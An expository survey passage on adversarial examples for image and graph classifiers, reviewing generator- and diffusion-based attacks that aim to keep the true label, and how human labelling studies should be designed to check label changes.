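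The experiment on rendered objects used half a million images of 3D models with known camera and lighting settings. The true label is certain because moving the camera does not turn one object into another. In over 71% of cases, the search made a network misclassify an object by changing the camera position, with an average change of only 1.83%. Changing the lighting succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.

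Madan and colleagues take these results as evidence that adversarial examples arise because most images are close to a true class boundary. The simple data supports this, but the rendered objects do not test it, because changing the camera settings never turns one object into another. The networks trained on rendered objects were also much less accurate than the Squiggles classifier, scoring between 58% and 82% on the 3D models used in training, so many of their errors could reflect ordinary difficulty with unusual views.

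### Counting label changes in graphs

Later work on graphs did count label changes at every radius. A graph consists of nodes, such as users in a social network, joined by links, and the classifier assigns a class to each node. People cannot easily check whether a few extra links have changed a node's class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses graphs generated from a known probability model, in which nodes of the same class are more likely to be linked. Each node also has features that give some evidence about its class.

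The researchers knew the model, so they could calculate a node's most probable class before and after any change, and they treated that class as its true label. This label is less certain than the one in Squiggles, because a node can belong to the less probable class. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most probable class changed when the researchers added links to nodes of the other class. K measures how strongly the features separate the classes.

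| Links added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 9.8% |

At K = 1, a classifier that kept its correct original answer under every change of three links would be wrong about the altered graph for at least 47% of nodes. Three links is a small budget by the field's standards, although nodes in these graphs average only about four links. When the features almost determine the class, as at K = 4, this budget is much safer. The same radius can therefore suit one dataset and be far too large for another.

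Gosch and colleagues call robustness beyond the point where the class changes over-robustness, which is the graph version of an invariance failure. At K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the robustness they measured in a common graph network. Letting the network also use the known labels of neighbouring nodes cut this share to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy. They also found that under strong attacks, the ranking of classifiers was the same whether or not it accounted for label changes, but under weak attacks it could differ. Ignoring label changes may therefore do less harm when choosing between classifiers than when certifying one.

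### Proofs that follow the true answer

If the true answer can be computed, a proof does not have to require the network's answer to stay constant. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, verified a network that estimates a camera's sideways position and angle from a simulated image of a road. The simulator produces the image from these two numbers, so the correct answer is known.

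They divided all the allowed camera positions into 960,000 small rectangles, each 0.1 length units by 0.1 degrees. For each rectangle, the method computes

1. the range of correct answers,
2. a set of images that contains every image the camera could take there,
3. the range of answers the network could give on that set,
4. the largest possible difference between a correct answer and the network's answer.

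The correct answer changes as the camera moves. The proof showed that the network's error never exceeds 12.66 units of position, out of a range of 80, or 7.13 degrees of angle, out of 120. For 99% of the camera positions and angles, the position error stays below 2.65 units. Sampling found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the proven limits are fairly close to the largest errors found.

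For a classifier, this method would require different answers on the two sides of a true boundary, so a perfect classifier would fail the test only in rectangles that the boundary crosses. Smaller rectangles would reduce the area where it fails. But the calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors for two dimensions, and the number of rectangles grows exponentially with the dimension. Even two intervals for each of the 1,200 numbers in a Squiggles code would give 2^1200 boxes. Yang and Rinard expect the approach to suit problems with few dimensions and an observation process that can be modeled precisely.

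### From curves to photographs

The 6% figure does not carry over to photographs because it depends on how the Squiggles generator scales its code, on having only two classes, and on how easily a curve can gain or lose a crossing. In a GAN trained on photographs, moving a distance of 0.01875 in latent space could leave the true label of almost every image unchanged.

The low success rate of latent attacks may not carry over either. Kindermans and Staats had far more data than ImageNet contains, and every label was exact. Photographs can have more than one reasonable label, such as an ImageNet photograph that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries, which they mention. Kindermans and Staats expect adversarial examples to persist even with a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet.

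Zhang and Sun describe how requiring a classifier to give one answer throughout a ball around each image effectively blurs each class's distribution over that ball. In every dataset they tested, the blurred classes overlapped more than the originals, which raised the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve.

In Squiggles, the generator defines the data, so every latent move produces a genuine curve with a known label. A generator trained on photographs adds another source of uncertainty, because a latent move may not produce a genuine image and the true label may be unknown.

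## Searching a learned generator for errors that keep the true label

No program can compute the true label of handwriting or a photograph, so a search for classifier errors has to make label changes unlikely, for example by limiting how far it moves in latent space or by using a generator that takes the class as an input. The search can check the classifier's answer automatically, but only people can check whether the true label stayed the same.

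### Sampling around an inverted image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, rely on short moves. They train an unconditional GAN and an inverter I, which maps an image x to a code. Training the inverter reduces two errors: the difference between x and the rebuilt image G(I(x)), and the difference between a random code z and the recovered code I(G(z)). The search around x then works as follows:

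1. Compute the code I(x).
2. Draw 5,000 random codes within a small range of it, generate their images and record the classifier's answers.
3. If every answer equals f(x), widen the range by 0.01 and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the image whose code is closest to I(x).

A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it, which takes about a quarter of the time. Neither version needs gradients, so both work on classifiers without them, such as random forests. The stopping rule compares two predictions from the same classifier and does not use the true label. If the inverter reconstructs x poorly, the prediction may change before the code has moved.

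On MNIST, with codes of 64 numbers, the average move was 1.24 for a random forest with a test accuracy of 90.45% and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with an accuracy of 98.71%. In a further experiment with 80 networks, the more accurate ones also tended to need larger moves. Zhao and colleagues propose using the size of the move to compare classifiers when no labelled data is available.

These moves are long compared with the distances between digits implied by the isoperimetric inequality. If the ten digits share the latent space equally and every image shows one of them, at least 94% of codes lie within 1.24 of a code for a different digit, and at least 98% lie within 1.61. The search may not end at a different digit, but a distance limit of this size does little to prevent it from doing so. The trend with accuracy is also hard to interpret at its limit, because a perfect classifier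 changes its answer only where the true label changes. Every "adversarial example" the search returned for such a classifier would be an image it had labeled correctly.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small moves keep the class, and that large moves sometimes changed it. They reply that this happens with classifiers that are hard to fool, so the distance needed to change a classifier's answer still ranks classifiers correctly. That is reasonable for a ranking, but it doesn't justify counting the images as errors. In another experiment, the classifier had to tell churches from towers. To change its answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. In that last case the image contains a tower, so the answer "tower" is arguably correct.

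A pilot study asked people about 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. People judged that 88% of the images made for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made for LeNet. They also judged the random forest's images to be closer to the originals 87% of the time. The study asked how natural the images looked and how close they were to the originals, but not which digit they showed, so a well-drawn image of a different digit could do well on both measures.

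### Three loss terms and a crowd

Song, Shu and colleagues start from a random code instead of a real image. They draw z⁰, choose a class y for a class-conditional generator to draw, and look near z⁰ for an image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class t. Gradient descent on the code z reduces the loss

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and

- L₀ = −log f(t | G(z, y)) is small when the attacked classifier is confident that the image shows t;
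- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) is small when the m entries of the code stay near their starting values;
- L₂ = −log c(y | G(z, y)) is small when an auxiliary classifier c is confident that the image shows the requested class y.

For an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer counts as success, L₀ uses the most probable wrong class instead of a fixed t. If the search ends without fooling the classifier, it restarts from a new random code.

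L₁ is a soft bound. It is zero while every entry of the latent code is within ε of its starting value, and beyond that it grows in proportion to the distance. The search can therefore move an entry further than ε if the drop in L₀ outweighs the rise in L₁. Song and colleagues added this term mainly to make the generated images more varied, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same image. It also keeps the code near one that probably generates an image of the right class. They set ε to 0.1 on MNIST.

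The L₂ term is meant to keep the image in its intended class, but its weight λ₂ was zero in every MNIST experiment. In those experiments, the label depended on the generator's class input and the soft bound. The auxiliary classifier had helped train the generator but was not used in their search. λ₂ was 100 for CelebA and for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then labelled the generated images. Five workers saw each image and chose either a class or "N/A", which was for images that were not legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote counted as the true label. In a test on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels, so careless workers can explain very little of the disagreement over generated digits.

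The first targets were two MNIST networks with pixel certificates, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For each network and each requested digit, the attack produced 1,000 images that the network classified as a different digit. The table shows how many of these images people labeled as the requested digit.

| Requested digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' network | Kolter and Wong's network |
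|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| All | 86.6% | 88.8% |

An automatic count, which compares the network's answer with the requested digit, would have scored all of these images as successes. People rejected about 1,340 of the 10,000 images for Raghunathan and colleagues' network and 1,120 for Kolter and Wong's, because they saw a different digit or could not agree on one. The published rates combine these two cases, so we can't tell from them how often the network's answer was right.

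The digit 1 accounts for about 38% of the rejected images for each network, perhaps because a 1 contains so little ink that a short extra stroke can turn it into a 7. An average of 87% or 89% is therefore a poor guide to any particular class.

### What the success rates mean

As Song and colleagues state, these results do not break the pixel certificates. The certificates cover changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to a given image, while the attack generates new images that need not be near any certified one.

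They also compare their 88.8% with the certificate for Kolter and Wong's network, which guarantees that no pixel attack of that size can succeed on more than 5.8% of images. The certificate's figure is a percentage of all the images tested, while the 88.8% is a percentage of images already selected because the network didn't return the requested digit. Because a failed search restarts, the 88.8% also doesn't measure how likely a random starting code is to lead to an error.

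An appendix gives a theoretical reason to blame the classifier when its answer differs from the requested class. In a random linear map with bounded, independent weights, the largest average change per output shrinks with fewer inputs and more outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so the generator should be more stable. But a trained generator is not a random map, and a small average change in the pixels is enough to add a stroke to a 1. For Raghunathan and colleagues' network, the prediction fails on that digit, because people rejected more than half of the images.

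Song and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained classifiers, choosing in advance which wrong class the classifier should output. A majority of five workers confirmed the requested class for 85.2% of images on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA, where the task was to tell female from male faces. All five agreed on only about half of the images. The attacks on SVHN and CelebA included L₂, but these figures can't show whether it helped, because the tasks differ and no attack was repeated without it.

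A variant of the attack also added trainable noise to the pixels, on the assumption that small noise doesn't change the true label. On MNIST the noise was limited to 0.3 per pixel, but Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit people saw in some images within that limit, without moving in the latent space. The assumption caused little error in this attack, because people confirmed the intended label for 85.0% of the images, almost the same share as without noise.

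Before testing whether the MNIST images fooled other classifiers, Song and colleagues also used the crowd labels to remove images that people had rejected. Without this filter, a network that correctly read an image showing a digit other than the intended one would have been marked wrong. Ordinary networks labelled 92.7% to 95.1% of the remaining images correctly, so most of the errors were specific to the classifier under attack.

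Images that people can recognise can still look fake. When workers saw a generated attack image next to a real digit, they identified the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pixel attacks strong enough to succeed about as often were easier to spot, and workers identified them 88% to 93% of the time.

### Training a generator to produce errors

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, object that this search is slow and still depends on its starting code. They also note that an image can satisfy the auxiliary classifier without looking realistic, so the method needs human evaluation.

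Their alternative is to train a second generator G′ that produces attacks directly. It begins as a copy of a class-conditional generator G. Further training reduces

α · H(f(G′(z, y)), t) + β · ‖G(z, y) + ρ − G′(z, y)‖,

where H is large when the classifier does not answer t, ρ is a small amount of random noise, and α and β are weights. The trained G′ turns any code into an attack in a single pass. It makes 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while the search by Song and colleagues takes at least two and a half minutes.

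The second term is supposed to preserve the class by keeping each attack close in pixels to G's own image for y. If that image shows the wrong class, the attack will too. β is only a weight, so it sets no maximum distance between the two images.

Wang and colleagues support the design with a theorem that the distribution of attacks approaches G's distribution as the largest difference between the two generators' images shrinks to zero. But at zero the attack images are identical to G's, so they fool the classifier only if it already misclassifies those images. The theorem gives no guarantee for the differences that an attack needs. Its proof also wrongly assumes that a small difference between images implies a small difference between probability densities.

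Against four MNIST classifiers with iterative adversarial training, AT-GAN's success rate was 90.0% to 99.7%, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for Song and colleagues' method. These rates depend only on the classifier's predictions, so an image that has really become a t counts as a success, and nobody can subtract such images from the total without a crowd check. The criticism that human evaluation is costly is fair, but the classifier's predictions alone don't measure whether an image kept its true label.

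### Editing photographs with diffusion models

Most recent attacks use diffusion models, usually Stable Diffusion, because they handle photographs better than GANs do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which edits a real photograph. It runs the denoising process backwards for a few steps to get a partly noisy latent code, changes that code, and then denoises it with the class name as the text prompt. The change to the code minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

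- The attack term is low when a stand-in classifier gets the image wrong. The attacker has full access to this classifier and hopes that the image will fool others too.
- The transfer term spreads the diffusion model's attention evenly over the picture, so that it no longer concentrates on the object named in the prompt.
- The structure term keeps the model's self-attention maps, which record the layout of the picture, close to those of the unedited image.

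The structure term and the small number of backward steps should preserve the content. Early denoising steps set the layout and later ones add detail, so changing only the late steps limits how much the object can change. Chen, Chen and colleagues warn that uncontrolled changes can lose most of the original meaning. Their transfer term makes the content harder to preserve because it weakens the link between the class name and the pixels that show the object.

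Several later methods make a similar trade-off. *SCA* (2024) changes the latent code of an inverted image until the classifier errs, using guidance meant to preserve the image's content. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which introduced APA, describes visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals. *Latent Transfer Attack* adds a soft penalty on pixel changes, which limits the size of the edit but doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its meaning.

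Attacks on detectors of generated images mostly avoid this difficulty. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) changes a code from the last one or two of 20 denoising steps, within a radius that grows from 0.05 to 0.3. A vision-language model writes a caption that is used as the prompt, and a penalty on pixel changes keeps the picture similar to the original. The correct answer is "fake" however the face changes, so the attack cannot alter the true label. The method won a competition that scored success against the detectors and structural similarity to the original, and no people labelled the images. The attack in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias*, which keeps the text prompt fixed, cannot alter the true label either.

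### Adding features of the wrong class

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates new images from noise to produce errors like those that classifiers make on ordinary photographs. Those errors often come from misleading context. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. *NatADiff* therefore adds features of the wrong class to its images.

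At every denoising step, one prompt steers the image towards the true class and another towards the true and wrong classes together. A setting μ, between 0 and 1, shifts the weight from the first prompt to the second. The attacked classifier's gradient also pushes the image towards the wrong class.

In earlier methods, this kind of gradient often led to changes too small for people to see. Such changes are poor examples of natural errors, but they don't change the true label. Collins and colleagues suppress them by averaging the gradient over transformed copies of the image, so that the classifier's answer has to depend on more visible features. This makes the images more likely to fool other classifiers, and probably also more likely to show the wrong class.

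A picture that contains two classes, like the ImageNet photograph of a dog and cherries, may have two reasonable labels. Collins and colleagues define an adversarial example by comparing the classifier with a perfect human labeller. They support the method with attack success, transfer between classifiers and statistical similarity to known test errors, but none of these can replace the human labeller in the definition.

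### Latent-NES and its measures of quality

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the probabilities that a classifier gives to each class. The paper adapts six existing pixel attacks to diffusion codes. One of them, Latent-NES, works as follows:

1. Run the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards to get a code for the photograph.
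2. Add small random vectors to the code and subtract them again, and record how the probability of the strongest wrong class changes.
3. Average these results to estimate which direction raises that probability, and move the code that way by at most 0.1 per entry.
4. Denoise by one step with the original class as the prompt, then repeat from step 2.

The search in step 3 stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. It makes up to six updates, each limited to 0.1, so the total change can exceed 0.1. The class prompt and the remaining denoising steps are supposed to pull the image back towards the original class.

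Two variants also change the prompting. Runner-up guidance adds a second prompt for the classifier's most probable wrong class. Prompt search slightly changes the numerical form of the original prompt.

The paper compares these methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers. ACA is an earlier attack that edits the code of an inverted photograph and relies on the diffusion model to keep the result natural. Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier still returns the original label. FID measures how much two collections of images differ statistically, and LPIPS estimates how different each image looks from its original; lower is better for both.

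| Attack | Accuracy | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 | – |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 |
| APA, strongest version | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | No original |
| Latent-NES, 360 queries | 24.2% | 59.6 | 0.109 |
| With runner-up guidance | 17.4% | 63.2 | 0.134 |
| With prompt search | 16.3% | 60.1 | 0.112 |

The accuracy figures can't be compared directly, because Latent-NES queries the classifier it attacks, while the four older methods attacked classifiers without access to them. More importantly, Chen, Cheng and colleagues collected no human labels, so the figures don't show whether the edits kept the true label. If an edit changes the true class and the classifier correctly predicts the new one, accuracy falls just as it does when the classifier makes an error.

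Neither FID nor LPIPS can establish that an image has kept its true label. Natural-looking images can get a low FID whatever they show. ACA has the lowest FID of the older attacks, but its LPIPS is by far the highest in the table, and in one example it inserted an extra aircraft into the scene. LPIPS is more informative, and the low value for Latent-NES makes large changes of content unlikely, but a small edit can still change the true class.

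Chen, Cheng and colleagues concede that runner-up guidance can add features of the competing class. With a moderate amount of guidance and no latent attack, ResNet-50, one of the classifiers, still returned the original label for 85.2% of images, which suggests that this amount does not usually change what the picture shows. Stronger guidance raises the perceptual distance (LPIPS) further, to about 0.165.

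A toy example in the supplement gives more cause for concern. The data come from three overlapping clusters with known formulas, one for each class. Over 100 starting points, the basic attack changed the classifier's answer in 10% of cases, prompt search in 49% and runner-up guidance in 100%. Some of the guided points may have moved into another class's cluster. The formulas make it possible to compute the most probable class of each final point, as Gosch and colleagues did for graphs, but the supplement reports only whether the classifier changed its answer.

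The comparison also includes Latent-HSJA, which uses only the classifier's final answer. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the original version, which searches the latent space of a GAN and suffers from errors in inverting the photograph. The attack starts at an image of another class and moves towards the original photograph while the classifier keeps answering with that class. This answer is correct at first and becomes an error only after the image's true label has switched, which the search cannot detect. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues' tests with 360 queries, the results still showed traces of the starting image.

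### How each device fails

Searching within a short radius keeps the true label only if the radius is shorter than the distance to the true boundary, which nobody has measured for these generators. Searches that widen until they succeed, like that of Zhao and colleagues, are more likely to cross the true boundary before finding an error when the classifier is accurate, because there are fewer errors nearby and the search has to go further.

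When the class is set in advance, as with the class-specific generators of Stutz and colleagues, the main danger is that the generator makes mistakes, which matter more as classifiers improve. Suppose that a generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of latent codes and that the classifier labels those images correctly. The table shows what share of the mismatches between the requested class and the classifier's prediction would then come from generator errors.

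| Classifier's error rate on correctly drawn digits | Mismatches caused by the generator |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

This calculation is for random codes. A search can do better or worse, depending on which kind of mismatch is easier to reach, and it did much worse for the digit 1 than for the other classes.

An auxiliary classifier c provides a second prediction of the label, but the loss is low whenever c predicts y and f predicts t, even if c is wrong. Song and colleagues hope that the two networks make largely unrelated mistakes, but a search that optimises against both can still find images that c misclassifies. Their generator was also trained to produce images that c assigns to the intended class, so c's prediction is weaker evidence of the true label than that of a network not used in the training.

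Text prompts are the loosest of these constraints. They steer the denoising steps without forbidding anything, while the attack pushes in the opposite direction. A picture can match the prompt "church" and also contain a tower. Prompts also work poorly when classes differ only in detail, as with ImageNet's many dog breeds. The most probable wrong class for a terrier is often another terrier, and changing the texture of its coat may be enough to make that class correct.

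## Asking people what a generated image shows

Researchers check whether a latent move changed the true label by showing people the resulting image, asking what class they see, and comparing their answers with the class of the starting image. The measured rate of label change for the same images can vary widely depending on the wording of the question, the answer choices, and how many people must agree.

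### "Which class is this?" and "Does this look altered?"

Many studies ask people only whether an image looks altered, but the answer doesn't establish whether the image still shows the same digit. A 7 drawn in purple looks altered but is still a 7, and a 7 that has become a neat 1 can pass for ordinary handwriting.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing unrestricted attacks on people, give a definition that includes both questions. They start from an image x that has exactly one correct class, which the classifier f gets right. The attacker turns x into x′ with no limit on pixel distance. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of people who give x the label y, and R_H(x) their rating of how real it looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if

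1. people's most common label stays the same: argmax P_H(y | x) = argmax P_H(y | x′);
2. the classifier disagrees with that label: f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′);
3. x′ looks about as real as unaltered images: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, for a chosen tolerance Δ.

The definition leaves out images generated from random codes, like those of Song and colleagues, because they have no original to compare with. Condition 1, label preservation, requires the most common answer to stay the same, so a large shift in answers can preserve the label while a small one changes it. For example, the label is still 7 if the share of people who read a 7 falls from 95% to 55%, but it becomes 1 if that share falls from 51% to 49% and everyone else reads a 1.

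The experiments in *SCOOTER* test only condition 3. They have three phases:

- **Preliminary checks.** Participants take a five-image test for colour blindness, then have to find the altered image in at least five of six pairs.
- **Rating.** Each participant rates 50 unaltered photographs, 50 attacked ones and six attention checks on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).
- **Analysis.** A statistical test asks whether the average ratings of attacked and unaltered images lie within 0.2 points of each other.

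The last phase uses an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test doesn't prove that there is none. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than 0.2, and the data have to rule this out.

In total, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings. The first three attacks in the table change colours and the other three use diffusion models. All six targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

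| Attack | Images that fooled the classifier | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin. The smallest gap among them was 1.1 points, for AdvPP. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between classifiers, also failed, with a gap of 1.0.

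These ratings are good evidence that people notice the changes, but nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed. A recoloured lizard is probably still a lizard. ACA is harder to judge, because Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

The user study in *Latent Transfer Attack* has the same limitation. Eight participants saw 50 clean images and 50 attacked images from each of four methods, one at a time, and said whether each was original or modified. They judged images from the paper's own attack original 19.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for clean images. So the attack leaves visible traces, but every one of its images could still show the original class. The paper presents the result as only a rough indication because the study was small.

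In that study, DiffAttack's images passed as original 57.0% of the time, but participants in *SCOOTER* rated the same method's images as clearly modified, probably because fooling an adversarially trained classifier takes larger changes. Results for one target classifier may therefore not apply to another, and the same could be true of results about class labels.

### Which images to show

Which images to show people depends on the claim being tested. To check whether reported classifier errors are real, researchers show people the images on which the classifier's answer changed. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues did this for images from VAEs, GANs and diffusion models in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). Such a sample cannot reveal invariance failures, in which the classifier's answer stays the same even though the correct label has changed.

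Testing a certificate requires showing people images from inside the certified ball, where the classifier's answer never changes. If the codes are drawn at random, people's answers show how common label changes are in the ball. A deliberate search can test whether any exist, but the share of label changes among the images it finds is a poor estimate of how common they are.

Filtering the images beforehand also affects the result. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) screened images with a classifier and two measures of pixel similarity before showing them to annotators. Their acceptance rates therefore apply only to the images that passed this screening.

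Fazlija and colleagues filtered the starting photographs instead. From 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they removed those that showed no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394. This makes sense because a photograph of two objects has two correct labels. They then kept only photographs that the target classifier labelled correctly with high confidence and removed any that looked edited, leaving 2,966. In a study of class labels, choosing easy photographs would probably lower the rate of label change, since clear examples tend to be further from other classes.

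### How to word the question

Merabishvili and colleagues told two annotators the intended class and asked whether the image was a valid example of it. Maryam and colleagues did not reveal the class. For digits, their participants chose from all ten classes or answered that the image was not a digit.

Telling people the intended class probably makes label changes look rarer. A picture halfway between a 7 and a 1 can pass for either, so people may say yes to "Is this a 7?" even if they would have called it a 1 unprompted. A "no" is also hard to interpret, because the picture could show another digit or no digit at all, and only the first is a label change.

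A full list of classes is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000. Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". If someone chooses "another real-world object", the answer shows that the label changed but not what it changed to, so it can't be used to check whether the classifier was right.

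Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, asked people to choose from a shorter list: the true label, the classifier's prediction, both or neither. They generated test images from edited captions, and some edits added a second object to the scene, so "both" was often the correct answer. A "both" answer means the classifier named something that is in the picture.

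People also need separate answers for "I see no class" and "I can't decide". *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of "unsure" answers as an ambiguity score, separately from label preservation. Suppose that people see the original digit in 70 of 100 images, another digit in 10 and no digit in 12, and can't decide about the other 8. Another digit then appears in 10% of all images, or 12.5% of those with a clear digit. If everything except the original digit counts as a change, the change rate is 30%. If people must choose a digit, they have to guess on 20 images, and the change rate can be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

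People may overlook an option to say that an image shows no digit. In the first *SCOOTER* experiment, many people failed the colour-blindness test because they never chose "I don't see a digit", and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to draw attention to it. In a label check, people who overlook such an option would assign digits to scribbles.

### How many people, and how many must agree

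Song and colleagues took the majority vote of five people, and Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of raters to agree on a new label. Maryam and colleagues showed each image to two people and excluded it if the two disagreed about whether it was valid. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) calculated label preservation only from images on which two people did not disagree.

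The table compares two hypothetical images that started as a 7. In the first, 30% of people now see a 1 and the rest still see a 7. In the second, 70% see a 1. For each image, the table gives the chance of recording a label change under each of these rules, if the people asked are a random sample.

| Rule | 30% see a 1 | 70% see a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person says 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Two people both say 1 | 9% | 49% |
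| At least three of five say 1 | 16% | 84% |
| At least seven of ten say 1 | 1% | 65% |

Two people have a 42% chance of disagreeing about either image. Excluding images that people disagree on therefore removes many of those near the true boundary, where the label is most in doubt. A study that does this should report how many images it excluded.

A strict rule is useful for proving that label changes exist, because the images it counts are hard to dispute, but it is poorly suited to declaring a region safe. Under the 70% rule, an image that 60% of people read as a 1 does not count as changed, even though most people no longer see a 7. Calling an image safe should require strong agreement on the original class.

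If the total number of answers is fixed, asking more people about each image means using fewer images. Spreading 300 answers over 300 images gives a better estimate of an average rate, while collecting five answers for each of 60 images gives a more reliable result for each image. *SCOOTER* is closer to the first design. For NCF, 61 participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 attacked images, fewer than two per image. This is enough to compare averages, but condition 1 of the definition concerns the most common label for a single image, so testing it would require several people per image.

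### Attention checks and control images

Careless answers usually add false label changes. If 5% of answers are random clicks among ten digits, a study with one person per image will record a change in about 4.5% of images even when no label has changed. Majority votes remove most of these errors, and attention checks screen out some careless participants.

As attention checks, each participant in *SCOOTER* saw three badly corrupted photographs, which an attentive person would rate as modified, and three images with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six. They invited 128 people to the first experiment. The colour test excluded 17, the comprehension test 16 and the attention checks 5. Another 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74.

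Attention checks should use images that nobody could reasonably misread. If they include ambiguous digits, they exclude people who see those digits differently, and the remaining participants will seem to agree more than people do in general. Fazlija and colleagues removed the hardest pairs from their comprehension test after the first experiment because too many people were failing it. The exact pass mark made little difference. When they also included ratings from seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right, the average rating for cAdv moved from −1.67 to −1.65.

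Control images show how often people would report a label change without a latent move. Real images from the dataset measure ordinary mistakes and disagreements. The image generated from the starting code is just as useful, because if it is supposed to show a 7 and people don't see one, the generator or the inversion caused the problem, not the latent move. When the question reveals the intended class, some images should clearly show a different class, to catch people who say yes to everything.

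Participants have to rate the controls in the same session as the moved images. Unaltered photographs in *SCOOTER* averaged ratings of 0.92 to 1.03 in four experiments, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. Participants apparently became more suspicious of every image when the alterations were harder to spot. People who see many ambiguous digits might likewise start to doubt the clear ones.

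### How many images

If the true rate of label changes were p, people checking n random images would find none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this probability is 4.8%, so finding no label change in 59 images shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The number of images needed is roughly 3/p. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 images, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If people find one label change, they need 93 images instead of 59 to show that the rate is below 5%.

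The calculation requires 59 independently drawn images, so 59 opinions about ten images are not enough. It also assumes that the labels are correct. At the 4.5% rate of false changes from careless clicking, the chance of labeling 59 images without a false change is about 7%.

The bound's scope depends on how the researcher draws the codes. If all 59 codes come from one latent ball, the bound limits the share of that ball where the label changes. If each is a random move from a different starting code, the bound limits the average share over many balls, and the label could still change much more often in a few of them.

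Neither sample can confirm that a certificate is right, because a certificate covers every code in the ball. In the earlier example of a code 0.5 from a flat boundary in 100 dimensions, only about one part in 26 million of the ball of radius 1 is on the other side. A researcher would need about 80 million images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those codes. If one person judged each image and took 6.8 seconds, as participants in *SCOOTER* did, checking a single ball would take about 150,000 hours.

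A single image from the ball refutes a certificate if people agree that it shows a different class, so it makes sense to search for likely label changes, as Tramèr and colleagues did with pixels, and spend the labelling budget on the best candidates. A search over thousands of images will also find some that people gave a new label by accident, so a second group should confirm any label change before it counts.

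### Images on which people disagree

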